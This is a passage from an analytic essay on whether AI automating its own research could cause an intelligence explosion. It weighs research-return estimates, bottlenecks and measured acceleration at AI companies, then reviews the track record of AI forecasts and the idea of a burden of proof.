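| 1.4 | 82% | 23 months | 3,200-fold |
| 1.9 | 72% | 14 months | 130-fold |

If r is only slightly above 1, it has to stay there while software improves a great deal before progress speeds up much. At 1.2, progress becomes ten times as fast only after software has become a million times as efficient. For comparison, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that between 2019 and 2026 better algorithms cut the computation needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, by a factor of about 700.

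Chan and colleagues get a tenfold acceleration in 17 months, which is faster than the table shows for an r of about 1.4. The formula above assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done, but their inputs imply 2.6 times as much. That is hard to reconcile with their own remark that extra researchers duplicate each other's efforts, and Ord, who presents the same basic equation, doesn't allow more than twice as much. If doubling the workforce gets only 1.6 times as much done, and r is still 1.4, the tenfold acceleration takes about 31 months. These differences change how fast the acceleration happens, but whether it happens depends only on whether r is above 1.

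### How good are the estimates of r?

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates of r that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made from historical data in three areas of AI research. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, with 90% intervals of 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Two of the three intervals include values at which progress would slow down.

Ho and Whitfill measured research by counting the people who had published papers in each area. This could overstate or understate the amount of research, because it is hard to tell who belongs to an area and which people outside it contributed.

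A more serious problem is that computing power grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the gains attributed to software may have depended on bigger machines. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but relatively small ones in small runs. Chan and colleagues accept that r would be lower if hardware grew slowly or not at all, which is the case they are modelling.

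Other omissions may instead make estimates of the speed-up too low. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training. They also treat a more capable system as if it were just more workers, although a single brilliant researcher may solve a problem that any number of mediocre ones can't.

We can use r to predict what would happen once AI does all the research. Until then, people do some of the work, and their number doesn't grow when software improves. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask whether today's partly automated loop could keep accelerating without extra people or chips. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%.

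Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that AI now made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the engineers' estimate was too high. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but add that each point probably raises productivity more now than it did in 2025.

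This conclusion is uncertain because the threshold depends on how fast software has been improving. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software becomes three times as efficient each year, but they also list an estimate of ten times for the whole development process. Using ten in their formula lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, which is below the 9% that the engineers' answer implies. Using 2.5, another of their sources' estimates for initial training at the largest scale, raises the threshold to 18%. Because these estimates differ so much, it is unclear how close the loop is to sustaining itself.

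### Do ideas run out too quickly?

Sceptics often point to computer chips as an example of diminishing returns. Thorstad cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chips still doubled in capacity about every two years because companies did far more research.

The same figures suggest an r far above 1. Over those 43 years, capacity doubled about 21 times. Companies needed about eighteen times as much research, or just over four doublings, to keep up that pace while productivity fell eighteen-fold. Each doubling of research therefore produced about five doublings of capacity. If AI software behaved like this, r would be about 5, and the loop would accelerate very quickly.

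The comparison favors the feedback loop, because Bloom and colleagues counted spending on equipment as well as people, while a software-only explosion would have to rely on existing equipment. But it still shows that falling research productivity is not enough to rule out an explosion. Chip research needed ever more people, and better chips did not supply them, whereas better AI might do the additional research itself.

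### Experiments, hardware and time

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other training that never directly reached the public.

Whitfill and another economist, Cheryl Wu, tried to work out how well extra researchers can make up for limited computing power, but their findings were inconclusive. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If a company has to test each idea in a run a hundredth the size of its largest, more efficient software improves the results of both the tests and the largest run, but the company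 can still run only the same number of tests. With a workforce 360 times as large, 360 times as many researchers would be competing to run them.

Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow like this. Researchers can already predict some features of large models from very small ones, and a bigger workforce might find better ways to do so. But some ideas help mainly in large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues in which algorithms became 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale and 2.5 times as efficient at the largest scale. Researchers who tested ideas only on small models could therefore miss many of the best ones.

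If the number of tests is fixed, AI can still help by choosing better ones. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, calculates the limit of this gain using a model in which intelligence improves the choice of tests but doesn't make them quicker. If one in ten experiments chosen by humans leads to an improvement, a researcher who never chose a useless experiment would find improvements ten times as often, and extra intelligence could not raise that rate further. If only one in a hundred succeeds, the limit is a hundredfold. The calculation leaves out the size of improvements, so a researcher who also chose bigger ones could gain more.

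Luuk mainly argues against stories in which AI quickly invents new physical technologies. In one simulation, even a perfect chooser needed 902 units of time to make every available gain when each test was slow, compared with 9.4 in a digital setting where tests were a hundred times as fast. Luuk accepts that the argument is weaker for purely digital work, which includes most AI research. But a training run can also be a slow test.

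There is some evidence that AI is learning to make good research decisions. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its researchers, Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, while Claude models from 2025 did so 50% of the time.

The largest training runs can take three months or more. At ten times today's pace, a three-month run would have to produce as much progress as two and a half years do now. Developers could avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving a model after its initial training, and more efficient software would shorten the run needed for a given level of ability. Ord calls the time taken by each cycle of AI improving AI the generation time, and expects it to reach a minimum. After that, progress could accelerate only if each cycle brought a larger proportional gain than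 the last. Chan and colleagues have no direct evidence on how much these slow steps would matter.

### Data, and work that AI cannot do

Much past progress in AI software came from better data. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of public model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. The newer datasets made training 12 times as efficient, while the newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Much of the gain came from collecting more of the internet's text and filtering it better, but Chan and colleagues expect that text to grow too slowly to support even today's pace of progress after 2028.

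Progress could still continue after 2028. Patel and Han suspect that filtering matters less for large models, and that better designs mattered mostly because they made large training runs possible. They also report AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could do much of the work on data, since it often consists of trying a change and seeing whether the model improves. In mathematics and programming, models already learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check whether an attempt worked. In biology, checking an attempt may mean waiting for laboratory results.

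If AI can improve only part of the process, the acceleration may be short. Suppose half of the computation in training goes to a step that AI can cut to almost nothing, and half to a step that it can't improve. Training becomes about twice as efficient, and then the gains stop. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, and less with inventing new designs.

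Tests of AI on research problems have given mixed results. In developers' own reports, summarised by Cunningham and colleagues, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but solve few complex debugging problems. These results are hard to compare with each other, and benchmark problems differ from the real work of training a model. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems have found better solutions than human experts to one problem in AI safety research. Another automated system wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, though workshops can have lower standards than the main conference.

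AI nevertheless does a growing share of the everyday work. Chan and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that nearly every part of the company uses AI, and that agents that run code help train, test and secure its future models. By August 2026, AI was completing 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision.

If AI did that 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI would have to take over at least 90% of the work, unless it also did the work better than people or sped up the work left to them. A rapid rise in AI's share of the work could therefore bring modest gains for some time, then very large ones as that share approached 100%.

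### Is progress already speeding up?

Companies often report how much more their staff produce with AI, but these figures are hard to interpret. At Anthropic, each engineer contributed about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code without regard to quality. METR's Thomas Kwa argues in *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold increase still implies that individual researchers became more than twice as productive.

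In a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) warned that people find it hard to give well-calibrated survey answers about how much AI helps them. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

A better approach is to measure whether the models themselves are improving faster, as METR did in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff numbers. They found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

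METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, without AI's help, Anthropic would have been improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident faster growth in computing power did not explain the speedup, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

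The estimate depends on how METR analysed the data. Reasonable alternatives gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Readers also have to take much of the explanation on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the removal, which it did, and could still publish its main conclusions. But outsiders can't check the 80% figure as Rubinstein could check the Riemann proof.

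The acceleration has a good alternative explanation. The blogger nostalgebraist points out (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024) that progress at OpenAI also became about twice as fast in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have caused it. The likely cause was a new way of training models to reason using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success and failure of its own attempts. Anthropic's models showed no such jump in 2024, so their acceleration in late 2025 might be the same jump arriving later.

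Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports part of this argument, because three of its four measures of ability sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. A new training method can therefore probably cause an acceleration of this size. METR itself thought causes other than AI had probably influenced Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025. The two explanations differ most in what they predict for the months since then. If AI's help is the cause, progress should keep getting faster as AI improves, whereas a single change in training would more likely raise the rate once and leave it there.

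OpenAI's record of pretraining loss shows a much sharper change. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, before reinforcement learning and other later training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. On a logarithmic scale, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

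The figures don't show what caused this. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled for two years to enlarge its initial training runs, and that solving the problem let it apply two years of human research and a large amount of unused computing power almost at once. Greg Brockman of OpenAI has described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as the result of two years of research. Such a backlog would make the loss fall very quickly for a while, then more slowly, without any help from AI.

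Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Since early 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's loss has broken sharply from its earlier trend while two capability indexes have not, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers. Until someone explains the gap, a sevenfold faster fall in loss is no reason to think that AI capabilities are growing seven times as fast.

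All of these measurements concern whether progress has sped up, and they are much weaker evidence that it will keep speeding up. If AI doubled the pace of research in 2026 and progress then stayed at that rate, that would be important, but it wouldn't be an explosion. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks that Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is roughly a doubling of the pace of progress that AI could plausibly have caused. She adds that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Whether it compounds depends on r and the bottlenecks, and we can't infer that from a single doubling.

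### How far should this move a sceptic?

AI companies have observed the first step of the loop, in which AI does a great deal of their research work. They have partly observed the second, in which that work speeds up progress. Progress at Anthropic has probably sped up and AI has probably helped, but a new training method could explain much of the change. The claim that progress would keep accelerating after full automation is an extrapolation from decades in which people did the research and hardware kept growing. It is mostly an assumption that limited computing power, limited data and slow experiments wouldn't stop the acceleration before progress was ten times as fast.

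Without evidence of this kind, a prior of about 5% seemed reasonable for the claim that AI progress that now takes years will eventually take months. The likelihood ratios below are judgements, and a careful reader could choose others.

- **AI's share of research: 3.** If the claim is true, AI should at some point do much of the work of AI research. But it could also do so and bring only a modest acceleration.
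- **The measured acceleration: 2.** This is in addition to the evidence about AI's share of the work. Other causes could have produced the same measurements.
- **The estimates of r: 1.5.** They are mostly above 1, but the intervals are wide and the growth of hardware probably made the estimates too high.
- **The productivity threshold and the failures at debugging: 0.8.** Both suggest that the loop is still weak, but we might see the same results a year or two before it became strong.

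Multiplying these gives a likelihood ratio of about 7, which raises a prior of 5% to about 27% and a prior of 1% to about 7%. Readers who started with either prior should find the acceleration several times as likely as they did before, but they still shouldn't be confident that it will happen.

The result depends heavily on the 2026 measurements. If Anthropic's acceleration and the fall in OpenAI's loss turned out to have nothing to do with AI's help, the ratio would drop from 2 to 1, and the first reader's probability would be about 16%.

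The evidence supports the singularity hypothesis that Thorstad criticises much less strongly. A tenfold faster pace of progress might need software a few hundred or a few thousand times as efficient as today's. For machines to then become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, the feedback loop would have to keep working well beyond the range of the historical data.

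## How often have doubts about AI capabilities turned out right?

Readers who distrust every number in an argument for rapid AI progress can still check how often similar arguments have turned out right. People have predicted thinking machines since the 1950s, and for decades the doubters were right. Since about 2022, the doubters have mostly been wrong about what AI can do, especially in mathematics, but often right that it would be slow to change the economy.

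### The promises of the 1950s and 1960s

In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. I. J. Good had once guessed that the explosion he predicted in science would come in 1978, but by 1970 he had moved his date for an ultraintelligent machine to about 1994, give or take ten years.

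Muehlhauser (2016) tested the common inference that AI forecasts are always too optimistic by tracking down the original predictions for Open Philanthropy and reading them in context. He found that the optimism of 1956 to 1973 was real but that people commonly exaggerate it. In 1970, for example, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human was three to eight years away, but Minsky vehemently denied having said it. The same article called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a robot could explore the Moon for months, when it could barely manage a straight corridor.

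Muehlhauser is less convincing about Simon's best-known prediction, made in 1960, that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. He points out that Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some problem solving and face-to-face services, but comparative advantage only determines which jobs are worth automating. Simon also said that machines would be technologically able to do all of them, and they still couldn't by 1980.

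A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists gives a better idea of what the field as a whole believed. About 27% expected computers to reach adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. Nobody had built such a computer by 2022, so more than half of them were wrong, but a large minority had been suitably cautious even near the height of the enthusiasm.

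After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The next boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about expert systems, programs for narrow commercial tasks. Some worked well, including one that configured computer orders and was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The long history of failed predictions of human-level AI is therefore mostly one episode involving a small group of people, and we shouldn't count it as dozens of independent failures. Karnofsky concluded from Muehlhauser's review that there was little reason to impose a massive burden of proof on well-researched estimates today.

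Commenting on a piece he had written 37 years earlier, the roboticist Rodney Brooks observed that each new group of enthusiasts really believes it has solved AI once and for all, and he includes today's enthusiasts for generative AI. If enthusiasts were just as certain in 1960, their certainty now is poor evidence that they're right. Brooks's point has less force against forecasts based on measurements, which the founders of the field didn't have.

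### Forecasts that people have scored

Simon and Minsky attached no probabilities to their predictions, so we can't measure how wrong they were. Recent forecasters have been more careful. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts faced 172 questions about threats to humanity, of which 38 now have answers.

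In this tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of the Olympiad gold that it won in July 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated how well language models would do on three benchmarks, one each for mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts. Across the four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 also surprised most experts.

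These forecasters greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air by 2024, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes a year and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

People who already expected fast AI progress made better forecasts about AI, though not perfect ones. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people who forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The organisers recruited them mainly through X and a monthly AI newsletter, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

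| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
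| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Their FrontierMath forecast was less bold than it looks, because a new OpenAI model soon raised the best score from 2% to 24%. They overestimated progress on software and underestimated it on cybersecurity, so the table shows no consistent bias on benchmarks. Their biggest errors were on revenue and public concern. AI companies earned almost twice as much as the forecasters expected, and the public worried about technology less than a third as much as they expected.

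### Mathematics

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in late 2024, the best models solved about 2% of its problems. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), which describes the benchmark from a contributor's point of view, people felt that it would stay difficult for models for years and that they would not get past 5%. Within months, models scored between 10% and 25%.

In August 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd forecast that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more bullish than most of the panel's other forecasters. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored this and many other forecasts from the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but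 by less.

Forecasts about famous open problems were worse. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median answer was about 2054. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that AI had solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Up to 10,000 AI agents had worked on it together. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November.

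A median date thirty years away still implies about a 4.5% chance that the event happens in the first two years, if the chance is the same every year. Experts on a forecasting panel were more optimistic. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reported a median forecast of 60% that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Under the same assumption, that implies about a 12% chance in the first two years. Todd gave it 7% by the end of 2027. On this reading, the survey's median of 2054 and Todd's forecast implied similar chances in the short run, and both were much too low.

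Mowshowitz reports that just before the Riemann announcement, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a proof in about 2035, and as recently as July they had expected it in the 2040s. Many people don't keep their forecasts up to date, so he thinks their real expectation was somewhat earlier than 2035, but nowhere near 2026.

Other forecasts are weaker evidence of error than they seem. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) had a median of December 2035, but only 17 people had answered. For a solution to count, the AI must work independently and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the result. Alpöge guided Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis, and referees may take years to check a proof of that length, so some of those 17 people may still be about right.

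### Where caution was right

Todd and most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd's forecast that the leading AI companies' revenue would reach $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 was probably too high. Superforecasters' prediction was too low. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by then, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

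The leaders of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted within six months took six to eighteen months. Bold predictions did worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Of the five it had settled by August 2026, the only one that came true was that AI would win gold at the Olympiad, on which Yudkowsky had made a bet. Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 failed, as did predictions by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic about AI agents at work and AI-written code. However, the website chooses "the loudest" predictions, which are probably less accurate than most.

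One of the failures also shows that a prediction's grade can depend on whether the grader measures AI's ability or its effect on a profession. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The website counts this as a miss because the number of American radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That is good evidence that hospitals still needed radiologists and that students would have been wrong to follow Hinton's advice. But it doesn't show whether software could read scans better than they could, so people who rightly doubted that AI would replace radiologists may still have underestimated the software.

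The most careful test of a bold forecast concerns *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, compared its first year with what happened. Progress on the quantities they could measure had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they revised to 75% in July 2026. The scenario had AI scoring 85% on the software benchmark by mid-2025, and the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion.

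Progress was slower than *AI 2027* predicted, but at 65% of the predicted pace, a change expected to take two years takes about three. Its authors were therefore much closer than people who had expected little to happen. Williams adds that Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for the years up to 2026 has held up surprisingly well. Neither result tests the most extraordinary part of *AI 2027*, because the steps to superintelligence were all still in the future when its authors graded it.

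### What to learn from a miss

When an event happens that one group of forecasters thought much less likely than another did, we can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far to shift our trust between them. Suppose one school gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold by 2025 and another gave it 30%. When AI wins gold, the odds that the more optimistic school has the better account of AI progress rise by a factor of 30/2.3, or about 13. A reader who had given the optimists' account a 50% chance of being the better one should now give it 93%, and a reader who had given it 10% should now give it 59%.

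If AI had not won gold, the odds would have moved toward the sceptics, but only by a factor of 97.7/70, or about 1.4, because the optimists had themselves put the chance of failure at 70%. It takes about eight such failures to cancel one success. In the long run, the optimists' forecasts do better than the sceptics' only if such events happen more than about one time in nine.

Nobody can judge a record by counting hits and misses without knowing how confident people were. Of the five bold predictions that AI Forecast Ledger settled, one came true. If one forecaster had given each prediction a 30% chance, and so expected one or two to come true, and another had given each 2.3%, the record would favour the first by about 3.4 to 1. If one had instead given each 90% and the other 10%, the same record would favour the doubter by 729 to 1.

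Several misses also count for less if they share a cause. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to all four of the AI results. Multiplying the four ratios of expert to superforecaster probability favours the experts by about 65 to 1, but this is valid only if the results were independent. All four depended on how quickly language models improved after 2022, so anyone who knew about the first result would have found the others much less surprising. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both failed to beat a simple rule that recent trends would continue.

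A missed forecast is most useful when the forecaster can explain it, and Todd gives three reasons for his. First, in early 2025 he didn't know whether a recent speed-up in AI progress would last, so he often picked a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. Second, he misread low benchmark scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings, but it is hard to see on an ordinary chart. Third, he expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas. He corrected the first two mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts became more accurate.

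People can also overcorrect after a wrong prediction. Around the time of the Riemann proof, the chance implied by a betting market that someone would settle the P versus NP problem in computer science before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% in about a week. An update that large requires a likelihood ratio of at least 19. Mowshowitz thought the old price was too low but the new one was an overreaction.

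Even the most bullish forecasters have revised their views more than once. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding was 2029, two years later than in his own scenario. By April he had moved it to mid-2028, mostly because coding agents were improving faster than he expected (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). After METR published its assessment of Anthropic's acceleration, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance. They now expect AI to surpass teams of the best human AI researchers in 2027.

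In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, the economist-blogger Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues that people have revised their forecasts too far and that their updates have been suspiciously one-sided. One piece of news on the other side was that Google DeepMind had caught up with its rivals' public models, although its own figures did not suggest that AI was speeding up its research as much as METR thought it was at Anthropic. That is hard to explain if AI's help with research now largely determines who leads. It is not yet clear what DeepMind's recovery means, but anyone who revised their forecast after METR's report should also ask how much to revise it for news like this.

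### Were the questions fair?

A forecast can turn out wrong by chance. The Olympiad usually sets two easy problems, two medium ones and two hard ones, but in 2025 it had only one hard problem, which was extremely hard. AI solved the other five, just enough for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) notes that those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and that only one other Olympiad since 2000 had so many at that level. With a normal set of problems, AI might have missed gold, and the superforecasters' 2.3% would have looked sensible. They would have been lucky, though, because several systems got perfect scores in July 2026.

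The choice of questions can also favour one side. People design new benchmarks around problems that current AI can't solve, so scores start near zero and have almost no room to fall. If AI is improving at all quickly, doubters will therefore tend to be wrong about benchmarks. Questions about rare disasters tend to favour doubters, because most of the disasters don't happen.

A third difficulty is that someone has to decide whether a prediction came true, which is easiest for tasks with clear answers. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Ajeya Cotra scored ten predictions she had made in January about what AI would do that year. Overall, AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected. But she noted that she had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are disproportionately easy for AI.

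The Riemann hypothesis is less open to these objections. In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, Yudkowsky says people had reasonably wondered whether AI was solving whichever famous problems happened to suit it. But for three decades before AI solved it, the Riemann hypothesis had been the example people gave most often of a result that would signal dangerously capable AI.

### Outside mathematics and coding

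AI progress was clearly ahead of Cotra's predictions in mathematics, a bit ahead in games, and roughly on track in video and logistics. For logistics, she had given AI an 80% chance of organising a child's birthday party for about twenty guests and a 20% chance of organising a wedding for a hundred. In August it was unclear whether any AI could manage the party, although every component seemed to exist, and the wedding was far off. Reliability and judgement matter more in organising a wedding than in finding a proof, where a mathematician can discard a thousand failed attempts and keep the one that works.

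Older forecasts show the same unevenness. According to a table in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, experts expected AI to write simple Python programs in 2026, but it did so in 2021. They also expected it to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020 and to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but neither had happened when the table appeared. Concluding from the Python result that experts always predict progress too late would have led to a bad guess about laundry.

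But some of the doubters' errors extend beyond mathematics and coding. The 421 forecasters in Epoch AI's survey gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk rating to "high" in 2025, which OpenAI did. They had underestimated how much help models would give non-experts.

In 2025 the professional forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks this was probably true at the time but no longer is (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) supports him. In the second quarter of 2025, ten professionals beat a team of the best AI forecasters by about 20 points on Metaculus's measure. In the summer of 2026 they won by 0.26 points, far too little to rule out chance, although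 the top four individuals were still human. De Neufville's doubt was right about AI in 2025 but would have been a poor forecast for 2026. Many doubts about AI fail in this way, because people expect the next systems to have the same limits as current ones.

### From benchmarks to superintelligence

There is little evidence that people who underestimated AI on benchmarks also tended to dismiss superintelligence. Such a link might have made their misses seem to discredit both views. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks. In the survey about 2025, people who expected AI to outperform humans at everything by 2030 scored slightly worse than people who expected it later, but the difference was too small to mean much.

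One reason is that people who agree about benchmarks can disagree about what they measure. Epoch AI notes that some people with long timelines don't expect slow progress on benchmarks, but think benchmarks are weak evidence of whether AI can do whole jobs. Tadepalli similarly says of the newer evidence that many doubters accept that AI may automate AI research, but expect the step from there to superintelligence to take much longer because AI will need data from other fields that is slow to obtain. METR's findings at Anthropic don't bear on that step.

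Surprising evidence isn't always strong evidence, either. Suppose that at the end of 2024 someone gave superintelligence by 2035 a 10% chance. They also thought AI had a 10% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2026 if superintelligence was going to arrive by 2035, and a 4% chance if it wasn't. Together, these estimates gave a solution a 4.6% chance, so the one in September 2026 would have surprised them. But the likelihood ratio is only 2.5, so their probability of superintelligence by 2035 should rise from 10% to about 22%.

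The size of that ratio should depend on why the person doubted. Someone who thought machines could recombine what people had written but never find a new idea should give up that argument and any doubt that rested on it. Someone who thought the need for laboratory experiments and factories would hold AI back has much less to revise, because a proof requires neither.

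## Who bears the burden of proof, and do high stakes move it?

People use "burden of proof" for three different questions about a claim: how likely it is, who should have to argue for it, and whether anyone should prepare for it. On the evidence available in late 2026, a reader might give a 27% chance to the claim that years' worth of AI progress will eventually happen in months, but that number doesn't settle the other two questions.

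### Debating, believing and deciding

In school debating, the burden of proof generally falls on the speaker who makes a claim, according to the website Debate Central. Without this rule, anyone could make a wild claim and leave everyone else to refute it.

A claim with a low prior needs strong evidence no matter who raises it, even if someone is only thinking it through alone. This burden is different from a debater's, who loses by failing to prove a claim. An unproved claim still has whatever probability the evidence gives it, which might be 1% or 60%.

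In decisions, the burden of proof depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a criminal court considers it ten times as bad to convict an innocent person as to acquit a guilty one. If p is the probability of guilt, convicting has an expected harm of 10 × (1 − p) and acquitting has an expected harm of p. Convicting is better only if p is above 10/11, or about 91%, so a jury that puts the chance of guilt at 85% should acquit. In a lawsuit over money, mistakes in either direction are about equally bad, and the same calculation gives a threshold of 50%. Courts don't do this arithmetic, but it helps explain why they demand much more proof in criminal cases.

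In 2007 the psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford used this difference to question how theorists of argument apply the legal idea. A court needs a threshold because it has to decide. In an ordinary discussion, people often just want to become more or less confident, and it may not matter whether their confidence passes a threshold. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) replies that lawyers have long practical experience with burdens of proof, and that some of their methods are useful outside the courtroom. Both views have a place in disputes about AI, since a parliament voting on an AI law needs a threshold, while two friends arguing about superintelligence don't.

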